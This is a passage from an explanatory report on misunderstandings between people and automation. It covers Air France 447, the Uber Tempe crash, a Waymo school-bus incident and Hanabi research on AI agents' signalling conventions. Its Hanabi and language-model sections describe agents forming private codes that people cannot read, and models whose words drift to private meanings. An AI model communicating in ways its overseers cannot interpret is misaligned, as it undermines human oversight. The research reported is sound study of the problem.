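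Breaking Defense treats the accident as a failed handoff from automation to people. Igor Cherepinsky, who ran autonomy programs at the helicopter maker Sikorsky, told the magazine that designers who can't solve a problem hand control back to a person, even one who may have no chance of success. The crew of Flight 447 did have a chance. In BEA's simulation of the first 50 seconds with the stick left alone, the aircraft rolled gradually to the left, but its pitch and altitude changed little.

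### Mode confusion

Mode confusion means misunderstanding which mode a machine is in or what that mode does. With a simple machine, a mode error is typically an action that would be right in a different mode, as in the Patriot order to bring launchers to "ready". In their 1995 article *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?*, Nadine Sarter and David Woods pointed out that modern cockpit automation can also change mode without a new command from the pilot, for example when a sensor reading changes or the aircraft reaches a limit. The pilot can then make an error by failing to act, because nothing has prompted them to check the mode. Sarter and Woods used the term mode awareness for the ability to track what the automation is doing and anticipate what it will do next.

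The change to alternate law on Flight 447 was of this kind. So was a change in the flight director, a pair of green bars on the main display that guide the pilot's steering. The bars disappeared when the airspeed readings failed, then came back several times without any action by the crew. Before the failure, they guided the pilot to hold the cruise altitude. When they returned at 02:10:26, they guided him toward a climb of 6,000 feet per minute, close to his actual rate of climb. From 02:10:47, for most of the continuous stall warning, their target was a climb of 1,400 feet per minute.

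The bars looked the same throughout, and only a short label elsewhere on the display identified the new mode. Neither pilot read the label aloud. The BEA thought the pilot flying had probably tried to follow the bars and might have believed they would keep him at cruise level. If so, this was a clearer case of mode confusion than the silent warning, and it happened early enough to help cause the stall. But the BEA could not confirm that he followed the bars, and his nose-up inputs began before the climb guidance appeared.

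### A formal test of the pilot's model

*Formal Verification of Human-Automation Interaction* (Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann, 2002) proposed a way to test whether a user's simplified model of a machine is good enough for the job before anyone relies on it. An analyst writes down the machine's states and the events that move it between them, then does the same for the simpler model a user would learn from the manual and the display. The analyst also specifies which states the user must tell apart to do the task. For a stall warning, these include "stalled" and "not stalled", because they call for different actions.

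The analyst then runs the two models side by side. Each event moves the machine model to a new state, and each signal that the user would notice updates the user model. A computer can search every reachable combination of states. A combination is an error if the machine's state calls for one action and the user model's state calls for another. The search also checks whether the user model leaves out something the machine can do, or includes something it can't.

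A simple user model of the A330's warning has two states: "stalled" when the warning sounds, and "not stalled" when it is silent. Pilots could easily have formed this model, because the aircraft's documentation did not explain how the warning worked. The comparison then runs as follows:

| Event | Machine model | Warning | User model | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal flight | Not stalled | Silent | Not stalled | Yes |
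| Angle of attack passes the threshold | Stalled, angle readings valid | Starts | Stalled | Yes |
| All measured speeds fall below 60 knots | Stalled, angle readings invalid | Stops | Not stalled | **No** |
| Pilot lowers the nose, and a measured speed rises above 60 knots | Stalled, angle readings valid | Starts | Stalled | Yes |

The search would report the third line as an error, along with the events that led to it. It would also show that teaching pilots about the 60-knot rule is not enough. When the warning stops, the aircraft may have recovered, or its angle readings may have become invalid. No user model based on the warning alone can distinguish these two cases, so the pilot needs another signal.

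A designer could add a light that means "stall warning unavailable", or keep the warning working at low speeds. If the warning kept sounding in the third line, the two models would match. BEA recommended that Europe's aviation regulator review how stall warnings work in flight when measured speeds are very low. A new rule would still have to prevent the false alarms that the 60-knot limit was meant to stop.

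Moses and Shamo (2013) propose a similar test in *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems*, based on what an operator can know. They describe the whole system as a combination of the states of the machine, the operator and the environment. An operator can distinguish two situations only if the information they have differs between the two. For example, when a car's warning light for low brake fluid is off, the driver cannot tell whether the fluid is fine or the light is broken. Moses and Shamo require an operator's knowledge to be sound, meaning true, and adequate, meaning that the operator can always tell when the system is behaving wrongly.

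A pilot who relied only on the A330's warning would fail the adequacy test, but the other instruments gave more information. At the last recorded moment, the aircraft was falling at 10,912 feet per minute, or about 108 knots, with a ground speed of 107 knots. It was therefore descending at about 45 degrees while its nose pointed 16 degrees above the horizon. Ignoring wind, its angle of attack was about 60 degrees, far beyond the angle at which a wing stalls. A pilot could in principle have worked this out, but probably not amid alarms in a falling aircraft. Moses and Shamo allow for this by limiting how many inferences the operator can make at once.

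Both methods have a serious weakness as explanations of Flight 447, because they assume that the operator notices and correctly reads each signal. The crew needed to act during the 54 seconds of continuous warning, but the machine model and the simple user model agree perfectly during that period, so Degani and Heymann's test detects no problem. The test can detect an ambiguous signal, but not one that people overlook or disbelieve.

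### Machines without a list of modes

The stall-warning example needs only three machine states. Larger systems are harder to search because each independent on-off setting doubles the number of combinations. Twenty settings give about a million, which a computer can handle. A neural network may compute thousands of numbers for each input, and if 1,000 of them could each take only two values, there would be 2<sup>1000</sup> combinations. Even if a computer could search them all, an analyst would need to know what each one meant for the task. A neural network's states don't come with labels like "has mistaken a truck for the sky", so the analyst cannot simply compare them with the user's model.

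Researchers have extended parts of the method, though not enough to solve this problem. In 2007 Heymann and Degani published a way to automatically generate a simpler user model and display from a full description of the machine. Moses and Shamo replaced modes with a more general account of knowledge and applied it to the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine. Both approaches still depend on an analyst being able to write down the machine's possible behavior.

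Another approach is to extract such a description from the learned system. In 2018 Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav did this for recurrent neural networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time. They trained networks to recognize strings that follow formal rules, such as correctly balanced parentheses. An algorithm then queried each network and built a small machine, with a finite number of states, that imitated the network's answers. The algorithm also found strings that some networks got wrong despite perfect test scores.

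An analyst could compare an extracted machine with a user's model using Degani and Heymann's method, but if the extracted machine differs from the network in some untested case, the analyst could approve a user model that fails there. Strings of a few symbols are also much simpler than the camera images or open-ended conversations that current AI systems handle.

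## Driverless cars that depend on a human: Tempe 2018 and Austin 2026

A self-driving car can hand over control by alerting a driver to steer and brake, or it can keep control and send a question to a remote worker. In Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, a test car alerted its driver a fifth of a second before it hit and killed a pedestrian. In Austin, Texas, in 2026, a driverless taxi stopped correctly for a school bus, sent a remote worker a question about the bus, received the wrong answer and drove on.

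### Tempe: how the labels changed

At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV travelling at 39 mph hit a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car with an experimental driving system. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat as the operator, whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) uses the car's data to reconstruct the ten seconds before the crash.

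The software detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It labeled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", and used the label to predict the object's path. For example, it normally expected a vehicle in a traffic lane to continue along that lane. The software also used the object's earlier positions, but according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, it disregarded them and made a new prediction whenever the label changed.

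| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
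| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course | Holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually |

The woman was walking from the car's left toward its lane. Radar detected her first and estimated her speed, but when lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later, the software treated her as a new object with no known speed. Each time her label changed, until the last change 1.2 seconds before impact, the software predicted that she would stay where she was. When a label lasted long enough for the software to calculate some movement, it predicted that she would continue along the road, as a car or bicycle would. It did not predict in either case that she would cross in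 front of the car. Labeling her a pedestrian might not have been enough, because the software could predict a crossing away from a crosswalk only from a pedestrian's movement, and only if the label stayed the same.

The software first detected a likely collision 1.2 seconds before impact. By then it could not steer around the woman, and stopping in time would have required braking harder than Uber's limit of 7 meters per second squared. To prevent violent braking for false alarms, Uber had programmed the software to hold back braking for one second in such emergencies, while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. The operator got no alert when that second began. When it ended, the car was about 12 feet from the woman and the permitted braking still could not prevent the collision, so the car sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. Uber had not designed it to brake hard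 just to make an impact less severe.

The car gave the operator 0.2 seconds' notice in the emergency, but it gave more in other situations. Before it left the area Uber had mapped, it sounded an early alert, and if the operator did not respond, it sounded another and began to slow down. When a sensor failed, it sounded an alert as it gave up control. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system alerted the operator that it was disengaging, and three seconds later she took control.

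### Could a driver who was watching have known?

The operator was not watching the road. Her phone account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. In the last three minutes, she looked down 23 times toward the bottom of the center console, where she had put her phone. Her final glance began six seconds before impact and lasted five seconds. She told investigators that she had been looking at the car's tablet, but the tablet recorded no touches in the 19 minutes before the crash.

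The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It also blamed Uber for poor oversight and for doing too little to prevent operators from becoming complacent. Uber had put two people in each test car until late 2017, when it gave both jobs to one person. Uber could not say how often managers checked the videos of operators, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed hers.

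Even an attentive operator would not have known that the software kept changing its label for the woman and its prediction of her path. The tablet showed the route and the car's movement, but not the labels or predicted paths. The car stayed at about 44 mph until about two seconds before the crash, when it began to slow for a planned right turn at the next intersection. An operator who noticed the slowing could have assumed that the car was yielding to the woman.

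But the operator did not need to know what the software had concluded in order to brake. Nothing blocked her view of the woman during the last 5.6 seconds, and the streetlights were bright enough. In a test four days later, a police officer driving the same car at 5 mph could see a stand-in from 637 feet away. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. The software made an error, and the operator, who was supposed to catch it, was looking elsewhere. The crash was not a misunderstanding in the ordinary sense, because the car gave her no message to misread until the last moment.

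Knowing more about the software could still have helped an attentive operator decide when to act. Operators told the NTSB that they often encountered people crossing outside crosswalks while the car was driving itself. Uber expected them to intervene only when a collision was imminent. An operator who saw the woman would have had to guess whether the car had detected her too, and the car would have moved 65 feet closer with each second of waiting.

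Uber could have used the changing labels to warn the operator. An alert after several changes might have sounded about three seconds before impact, which is roughly how long the operator had earlier needed to take over. But if the labels of harmless objects also changed often, operators would have learned to ignore the alert.

A simulation of the Volvo's factory-fitted safety system gives a better idea of what an earlier warning could have achieved. Uber's software switched that system off whenever it was driving, because the two sets of radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements, assuming the system's sensors worked perfectly. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before. Even if the driver did nothing, the car would have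 avoided her in 17 versions and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

Before it resumed testing in December 2018, Uber turned Volvo's system back on and put a second person in each car again. It also changed its own software to keep an object's earlier positions when the object's label changed, to allow for people crossing outside crosswalks, and to brake in an emergency without the one-second wait. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software labeled the woman a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time. The car no longer needed the operator to intervene in that situation, but the changes did not make the software's uncertainty any easier to see.

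### Austin: a question with one word for an answer

Waymo's taxis have no driver to take over, but the software can contact remote assistance workers, who provide information or advice while the car keeps control. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) compares this to phoning a friend. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote workers are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. They do not monitor the cars continuously. Each worker answers a request, then returns to a pool and waits for a request from another car.

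At about 7:55 am on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. Texas law requires drivers to stop for these signals. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account based partly on video. Three other vehicles then passed the bus.

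The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After another vehicle had passed, a worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still extended, and the vehicle behind it followed. Nobody was hurt.

The worker's answer could not convey most of what was happening on the street. Whether a car should wait depends on what kind of vehicle has stopped, what its lights and arms are doing, and whether children may cross. The question combined the first two into a single category, "school bus with active signals", and left out the third. The car would have received the same "no" if the vehicle was not a school bus, if it was a school bus with its signals off, or if the worker could not see any signals. "No" could also have been a correct answer about a different vehicle, if the worker misunderstood what "this"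 referred to.

The worker was also not asked whether the car should stay where it was. A worker who was unsure about the lights might still have known that waiting was safer. Because the car was already stopped, a mistaken "Yes" would have delayed it briefly, whereas a mistaken "No" could send it past children getting on a bus.

The software should therefore weigh the answer against the evidence from the car's own sensors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software calculates a 90% probability that the signals are active, and that workers answer such questions wrongly 2% of the time. Before the answer, the odds that the signals are active are 90 to 10. After a "No", they are 90 × 2 to 10 × 98, or 180 to 980, which is still a 16% chance. A car that waited for better evidence would lose a few seconds. If the starting probability had been only 50%, the same answer would have reduced it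 to 2%. The NTSB reports that the car moved after receiving the answer, but not what probability the software had calculated or how much weight it gave the answer.

In a letter of 17 February published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), Waymo says that its software checks each suggested path and rejects any that are unsafe. The software can do this because the car's sensors detect whether a path is clear. A wrong answer about a bus's signals is harder to catch, because the software would have to check it against its own reading of the signals, which is what it needed help with. The road ahead may also be clear while the signals still require the car to wait.

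### What the findings leave open

The NTSB has not said what the worker saw. Waymo's remote staff can watch live video from a car's exterior cameras, but in its preliminary account the NTSB does not say which view this worker had or whether it showed the lights and stop arms. It was daylight and the weather was clear, which rules out darkness and rain as explanations. The NTSB also does not say how long the worker took. In its letter, Waymo gives only an average of "a matter of seconds" for the whole exchange. Waymo also says it measures workers by correctness and handling time. Measuring handling time could encourage them to hurry, though there is no evidence that this worker did.

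Without those details, no one can tell whether the worker misread the question or misperceived the bus. A recording of the worker's screen and an interview with the worker would help. If the worker noticed the flashing lights but thought the question was about something else, the cause was a misunderstanding. If the lights looked off to the worker, the cause was misperception or poor video.

Other traffic may also have played a part. Four other vehicles passed the bus before the worker answered, and either the software or the worker could have taken this as a sign that the signals were off. The Reuters report *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (Shepardson, 2026) says that the passing vehicles prompted the question. The NTSB gives the order of events but does not say that the vehicles prompted it.

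Waymo's cars had already driven past school buses because of a different fault, which led to a recall in December 2025. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped or slowed for a school bus, then moved out of the way because the software determined that they might be blocking it or another priority vehicle. The fault appeared after an August software release changed how the system predicted the behavior of other road users. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to it and updated all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November, eight weeks before the Austin incident. In these cases, the software caused the cars to abandon a correct stop without any wrong answer from a remote worker.

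The update did not end the violations. In November 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the update was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, and NHTSA has not yet determined why the later incidents happened. Remote workers may have contributed to some of them, but so far the evidence for that comes from one case.

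In a brief public response to the NTSB, Waymo said it appreciated the agency's work, Shepardson reports. The Austin school district had asked the company in 2025 to stop operating around schools during pick-up and drop-off times until it could ensure its cars would obey the law, and Waymo had refused. After NHTSA opened its inquiry, Waymo said it had significantly improved its cars' behavior near school buses and had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

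In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, expected the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months. Koopman also noted that a stop sign on a bus means something different from one on a post. Software that learns to drive from examples has difficulty with such rare signals with special rules, though Koopman did not claim to know whether this caused the Austin incidents.

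Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven self-driving vehicle companies about their remote workers, and all seven refused to disclose how often those workers help, according to the office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. The report criticizes Waymo for employing about half its remote staff in the Philippines, where they need a local driver's license but not an American one. It also warns that slow connections could lead to outdated advice. Neither problem seems likely to explain the Austin mistake, because the worker was in Michigan and Waymo's typical one-way delay for its US centers is 0.15 seconds, which matters little when a car is standing still. The report also raises the more useful question of why the car followed the worker's answer.

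### Handing over control or handing over a question

Handing a person a question is usually easier than handing over control because the person has less to do. An operator who suddenly has to drive must work out what is happening and act before the car hits something. Waymo's remote workers only have to answer the car's question, and the company says it does not use them to avoid collisions. In Austin, the car was standing still and could have waited for a second opinion.

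But someone who answers a question has less chance to correct a mistake in how the machine represents the situation. The operator in Tempe could have braked for the woman without knowing how the software had labeled her. The worker in Austin had not been watching before the question arrived, and answering "No" could not correct the question itself. Some companies give remote staff more control. Tesla told Markey's office that its workers can drive a car at up to 10 mph as a last resort. Driving remotely requires a better view of the surroundings and a faster connection than giving advice does.

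Handing over a question also works only if the software can detect when it needs help. In Tempe, the software kept changing its label for the woman but treated each new prediction as good enough to act on, so nothing would have prompted it to ask for help until it was too late. Waymo partly addresses this by having its cars send questions in ambiguous situations even when the software could confidently proceed. This can catch some errors the software misses, but it also gives workers more chances to replace a correct judgment with a wrong answer. Waymo says that the software resolves most of its questions before a worker answers, and that the car keeps driving itself in the meantime.

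Better questions might prevent some of these errors. Waymo could ask about the vehicle and its signals separately, offer "can't tell" as an answer, and tell workers that the car will drive on if they answer "No". It could also require stronger evidence to pass a bus than to keep waiting. Researchers could test whether the wording matters by showing trained workers the same recordings of school buses, for the same length of time, with different versions of the question.

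## Hanabi: AI players whose signals people cannot read

The remote worker in Austin could give only a one-word answer to the car's question. Players of the card game Hanabi face a similar limit, and researchers have used the game to study how an AI player and a person can interpret the same short message differently. Hanabi players don't have to keep watch for hours or react within a second, so inattention and lack of time explain much less of the misunderstanding than they do in the accidents.

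Two to five players work together to build five piles of cards, one for each color, in order from 1 to 5. Players can see everyone's cards but their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses one of eight shared tokens to give a hint. To give a hint, the player names a color or a number and points out every matching card in a partner's hand. Discarding a card returns one token to the team. The team loses one of its three lives when someone plays a card that does not fit, and the game ends when it loses the third. The score is the number of cards played correctly, up to 25. Some studies give a team zero if it loses all its lives and others let it keep its points, so scores from different studies are hard to compare.

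Hints are too scarce to describe every card fully, so good players use them to convey more than their literal meaning. In *Off-Belief Learning*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) give the example of a group that agrees to reveal a card's color only when the card is ready to play, so that "green" also means "play this".

Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, measured how much people gain this way. Suppose the hints and visible cards leave eight equally likely possibilities for a card, and three of them would fit a pile. The literal evidence then gives a five in eight chance that playing the card will fail. Across 9,017 plays in public games between people, cards failed 26 percentage points less often than such calculations predicted. The players' chosen cards failed 5.3% of the time, compared with 15.6% if they had always chosen the card that was safest on the literal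 evidence. These players belonged to an online community that publishes and teaches its own conventions, so casual players probably gain less.

### Lewis's signalling game

David Lewis's 1969 work on conventions included a much simpler game. A speaker sees which of several states is true and sends a signal that has no preset meaning. A listener sees only the signal and chooses an action, and both win if the action suits the state.

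Suppose a card is either playable or unplayable, and the speaker can say only "red" or "blue". The players can let "red" mean playable and "blue" unplayable, or the reverse. They win every time if they share either convention, but lose every time if the speaker learned one and the listener learned the other, even though each follows their own convention perfectly.

With n states and n signals, there are n! one-to-one conventions. If two players each learn one at random, the listener has a 1 in n chance of correctly interpreting the speaker's signal for any given state, which averages to one correct interpretation across all n states. With five states, there are 120 conventions, and the listener interprets the signal correctly 20% of the time, which is no better than guessing. More than a third of such pairs do not agree on the meaning of any signal.

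### How self-play produces private codes

In self-play, an agent learns by playing with copies of itself. Self-play has produced superhuman players of chess and Go, which are competitive games. In a cooperative game, it can produce a signaling code that only the copies share.

A small game from Hu and colleagues shows how this happens. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob must guess which. They gain 10 points if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong. Alice can switch on a light without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob can see the pet. Either player can also end the game for a small reward.

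Suppose that early in training Alice happens to switch on the light for 55% of dogs and 45% of cats. When the light is on, Bob gains 1 point on average by guessing "dog" and loses 1 by guessing "cat". Training therefore pushes Bob toward "dog", which rewards Alice for using the light more consistently for dogs. Eventually the light always means "dog". If Alice had happened to use the light more for cats at the start, it would have come to mean "cat" and the players would have earned the same score, so training favors neither code.

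Hu and colleagues ran the training ten times and paired each Alice with every Bob. About half the pairs scored +10 and the rest −10. Removing the barrier would have earned 5 points with any sensible partner, but an agent that always plays with copies of itself has no reason to give up points to remove it.

*The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), which proposed the game as a test for AI, reported that teams of separately trained agents scored only slightly above zero. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) trained 12 agents by a leading self-play method. The agents averaged 23.97 points with copies of themselves but 2.52 with one another. One agent used a certain color hint to tell its partner to discard the first card, while another took the same hint as an instruction to play the second, even though both had the same true information about which cards were that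 color.

### Other-play

Other-play, the remedy Hu and colleagues proposed in 2020, trains an agent to avoid conventions that a stranger could not guess. They explain it with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. An agent trained by self-play learns to choose one of the nine, which scores 1 point with a copy of itself but only 0.11 on average with a stranger who chooses independently among the nine. The 0.9 lever is the better choice because it is the only one that both strangers can single out.

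To use other-play, a designer lists the ways of relabeling the game that leave it unchanged. In Hanabi these are the 120 ways of rearranging the five colors. At the start of each training game, the program gives each player a different random relabeling, so one player's red may be the other's blue. The agents then learn from their scores as usual. A code such as "red means play your oldest card" fails because the partner may see a different color, so the agents learn signals that work under any relabeling.

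Let π be the agent's policy, its rule for choosing moves, and let J be the average score of two policies playing together. Self-play maximizes J(π, π). Other-play maximizes the average of J(π, φ(π)) over all the relabelings φ.

Hu and colleagues then asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and lost all three lives in 45% of games. With the self-play agent, they averaged 9.15 points and lost all three lives in 85% of games. The self-play agent had averaged about 21 points with agents that differed from it only in their random starting point, so its score with similar AI players was a poor guide to its score with people.

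Other-play removes only the arbitrary choices that the designer has listed. Rearranging the colors does not disrupt a rule such as "any color hint means play your fifth card", which one of the agents learned. In *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) showed more generally that when several incompatible policies tie for the best other-play score, the method does not reliably choose the same one each time.

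### The MIT Lincoln Laboratory study

*Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña et al., 2021) tested whether people would want other-play as a teammate. It compared other-play with SmartBot, which follows hand-written rules based on common human conventions. After a practice game, 29 people played three games with each agent, in varying order and without being told which was which. They answered questions after each game and compared the agents at the end.

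Scores did not differ significantly between SmartBot and the other-play agent, but the players preferred SmartBot. They trusted it more, understood it better and thought it was the better player. Their answers on mental workload were split. Some players found the other-play agent less work only because they had given up on cooperating with it. One player said after it ignored several hints, "I gave him information and he just throws it away."

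The 19 players who rated their own experience highly gave other-play worse ratings than the 10 novices did, while the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. The three people who reached 24 points in a game with other-play all reported the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. One of them had scored 70 points over three games with other-play and 35 with SmartBot.

The experts probably had the most trouble because they knew the most conventions to misapply. But the study did not record what each player thought a hint meant, so its data can't distinguish misread signals from bad moves. It was also small and used random decks, so it could have missed a real difference in scores.

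### Off-belief learning

Off-belief learning, which Hu and colleagues published in 2021, controls how an agent interprets its partner's past moves. It works in four steps:

1. Start with a player that makes random moves.
2. Train a model to estimate the hidden cards as if this random player had made every past move. If a random player hints "green", the card is green, but the choice of hint reveals nothing more.
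3. Train a new agent to make the best moves given those estimates, assuming that both players will follow its policy from now on. It learns to give hints whose literal content is useful, because its partner will act on them.
4. Repeat the process with the new agent in place of the random player. The resulting "level 2" agent interprets a hint as coming from someone who shares useful facts, so it can infer somewhat more than the hint's literal content.

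Agents cannot develop a private code, because the interpretation of past hints is fixed before they learn which hints to give. Hu and colleagues proved that a given starting player leads to only one policy, so in theory separately trained agents end up the same. In the pet game, the level 1 agents gave up points to remove the barrier and scored 5 points with one another. The agents must assume that their partner will play sensibly in future turns. Agents trained to expect random moves in the future as well as in the past ended the game instead, because showing the pet to someone who guesses at random achieves nothing.

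Hu and colleagues tested the methods in two-player Hanabi, including games with an agent trained to imitate people's moves from an online game site:

| Training method | Score with a copy | Score with a separately trained agent | Score with the human imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
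| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

The self-play agents had a different network design, so their row is only roughly comparable. At level 1, a team can score almost 21 points from literal information alone. The higher levels add conventions without losing compatibility, because each builds on the level below in a predictable way. Even so, level 4 scored much lower with the human imitator than with separately trained level 4 agents. Part of that gap may come from the imitator's mistakes, since networks that only copy human moves often play badly in unfamiliar positions.

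### Newer tests with people and their stand-ins

In *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with 241 people and eight agents. Each person played four games with each of two agents. Off-belief agents earned some of the highest teamwork ratings and scored better with people than other-play did. Other-play received low ratings despite having the best average score with unfamiliar AI partners. The team's score correlated only weakly with the rating (0.20, excluding an agent that moved at random).

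People in the larger study rated SmartBot and other-play about equally. This may differ from the 2021 result because most of them had little experience of Hanabi, and novices in 2021 had also rated the two agents similarly.

The 2025 study also found evidence that the AI made plain errors. Players could press a button when their partner's last move seemed questionable. In 43% of the presses that followed an AI playing a card, the AI already had enough information to determine that the card would not fit. These errors can explain why people disliked those moves, even without a difference in conventions.

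Tests with people are slow, so Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, built simulated players to replace them. They trained networks to copy moves from more than 100,000 two-player games, then improved them through self-play with a penalty for departing from the human style. The two-player versions predicted a person's exact move 63% of the time. Agents trained with level 4 off-belief learning averaged 21.04 points with the simulated players, compared with 13.91 for other-play and 10.16 for ordinary self-play. Off-belief learning used no human games, yet it beat methods that learned from the small set of games released for the challenge. The simulated players had learned only one community's conventions, and the researchers had not yet tested them against real people.

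Ordinary self-play can also do better than its early results suggested. *High entropy leads to symmetry-equivariant policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) reports that more randomness during training makes separately trained agents compatible, and in three-player Hanabi they beat the previous best score of 23.02. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) tested this method in three other games, where it did not always work. In a card-matching game, the gap between agents' performance with copies of themselves and with separately trained partners never closed. In a cooking game, it closed only after the extra randomness had badly damaged their play with copies.

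The clearest evidence that people read intentions into an AI's hints comes from older games that Fukushima and colleagues reanalyzed in 2026. The 228 participants had been randomly assigned one of three AI partners in each game. Two of the partners chose hints by reasoning about how the person would interpret them, and the third did not. If the hints are taken literally, the cards people played had a 38% to 41% chance of failing, depending on the partner. But the actual failure rate ranged from 14.4% with the best partner to 34.4% with the one that did not reason about interpretation. Two participants supplied more than half the plays, but the difference also appeared when the researchers compared the same person's games with different partners.

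Off-belief agents still lack some human conventions. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, found that people and the higher-level agents gain similar amounts from most kinds of hint. The main exception is a hint that points to one card but is meant to make the player play another. After a color hint of this kind, people's plays failed 61 percentage points less often than the literal evidence predicted, compared with 14 points for level 5 agents. These plays are rare, and level 5 agents still outscored the average human game. But one of these agents would probably misunderstand a person who relied on such a hint.

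### Systems trained on human language

Language models learn what "green" means from human writing, so they should be less likely to develop the private codes of self-play. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 17 language models on Hanabi, and the best averaged about 15 to 18 points. When they mixed a stronger model with a weaker one, the team's score landed between the two models' own scores instead of collapsing. The models may be compatible because they share conventions from their training text, or because they read most hints literally. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may play much better.

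A model can know a language without knowing a particular group's conventions. In the coordination challenge, the language model DeepSeek-R1 averaged 5.43 points with the two-player stand-ins. When Dizdarević and colleagues added a written description of the community's conventions to its instructions, it averaged 9.91, but it still lost all its lives in at least half the games. In three-player games, the description hardly helped, raising the average from 14.38 to 14.62. Each average comes from only 100 games. Hospital staff and ships' crews also have their own shorthand, which a model fluent in English could misread.

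Further training could also weaken the conventions a model starts with. In *The Curious Case of Representational Alignment*, Kouwenhoven, van Dijk and colleagues (2024) trained a speaker and a listener on a version of Lewis's game in which the listener had to pick out the image the speaker described. Both started with a network that already recognized image features, but their messages had no preset meaning. As they learned to communicate, their internal representations grew more like each other's and less like the original image features. They succeeded at the game without necessarily describing what a person would see in the image.

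Adding a penalty for drifting away from the images prevented this without reducing the pair's success. A language model starts with much more human meaning than these agents did, but training that rewards two models only for understanding each other could still give ordinary words private meanings. This could also happen when one model translates a network's activations into text for another to decode.

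## Experiments on whether people can tell when an AI is wrong

An operator who understands an AI's recommendation still has to decide whether to accept it. A driver can see that a suggested route ends at a closed bridge, but many operators cannot check a recommendation directly and have to judge it by how often the AI is right in similar cases.

Suppose that accepting a right answer gains g, accepting a wrong one costs l, and abstaining scores zero. If the AI is right with probability p, accepting scores pg − (1 − p)l on average. That is better than abstaining only when

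p > l/(g + l).

If accepting a wrong answer loses as much as accepting a right one gains, the operator should accept the AI's answers whenever they are right more than half the time. If the loss is four times the gain (g = 1, l = 4), they must be right more than 80% of the time.

An AI can pass this threshold overall and fail it for some kinds of case. Suppose it handles 90 common cases and 10 rare ones:

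| Cases | Right | Wrong | Score if the operator accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 85 | 5 | 65 |
| Rare | 5 | 5 | −15 |
| All | 90 | 10 | 50 |

An operator who knows only that the AI is right 90% of the time will always follow it and score 50. An operator who can recognize the rare cases where the AI is wrong, and abstains from them, will score 65. Recognizing those cases requires a mental model of the AI's error boundary, the line between the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong.

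### Learning an error boundary by trial and error

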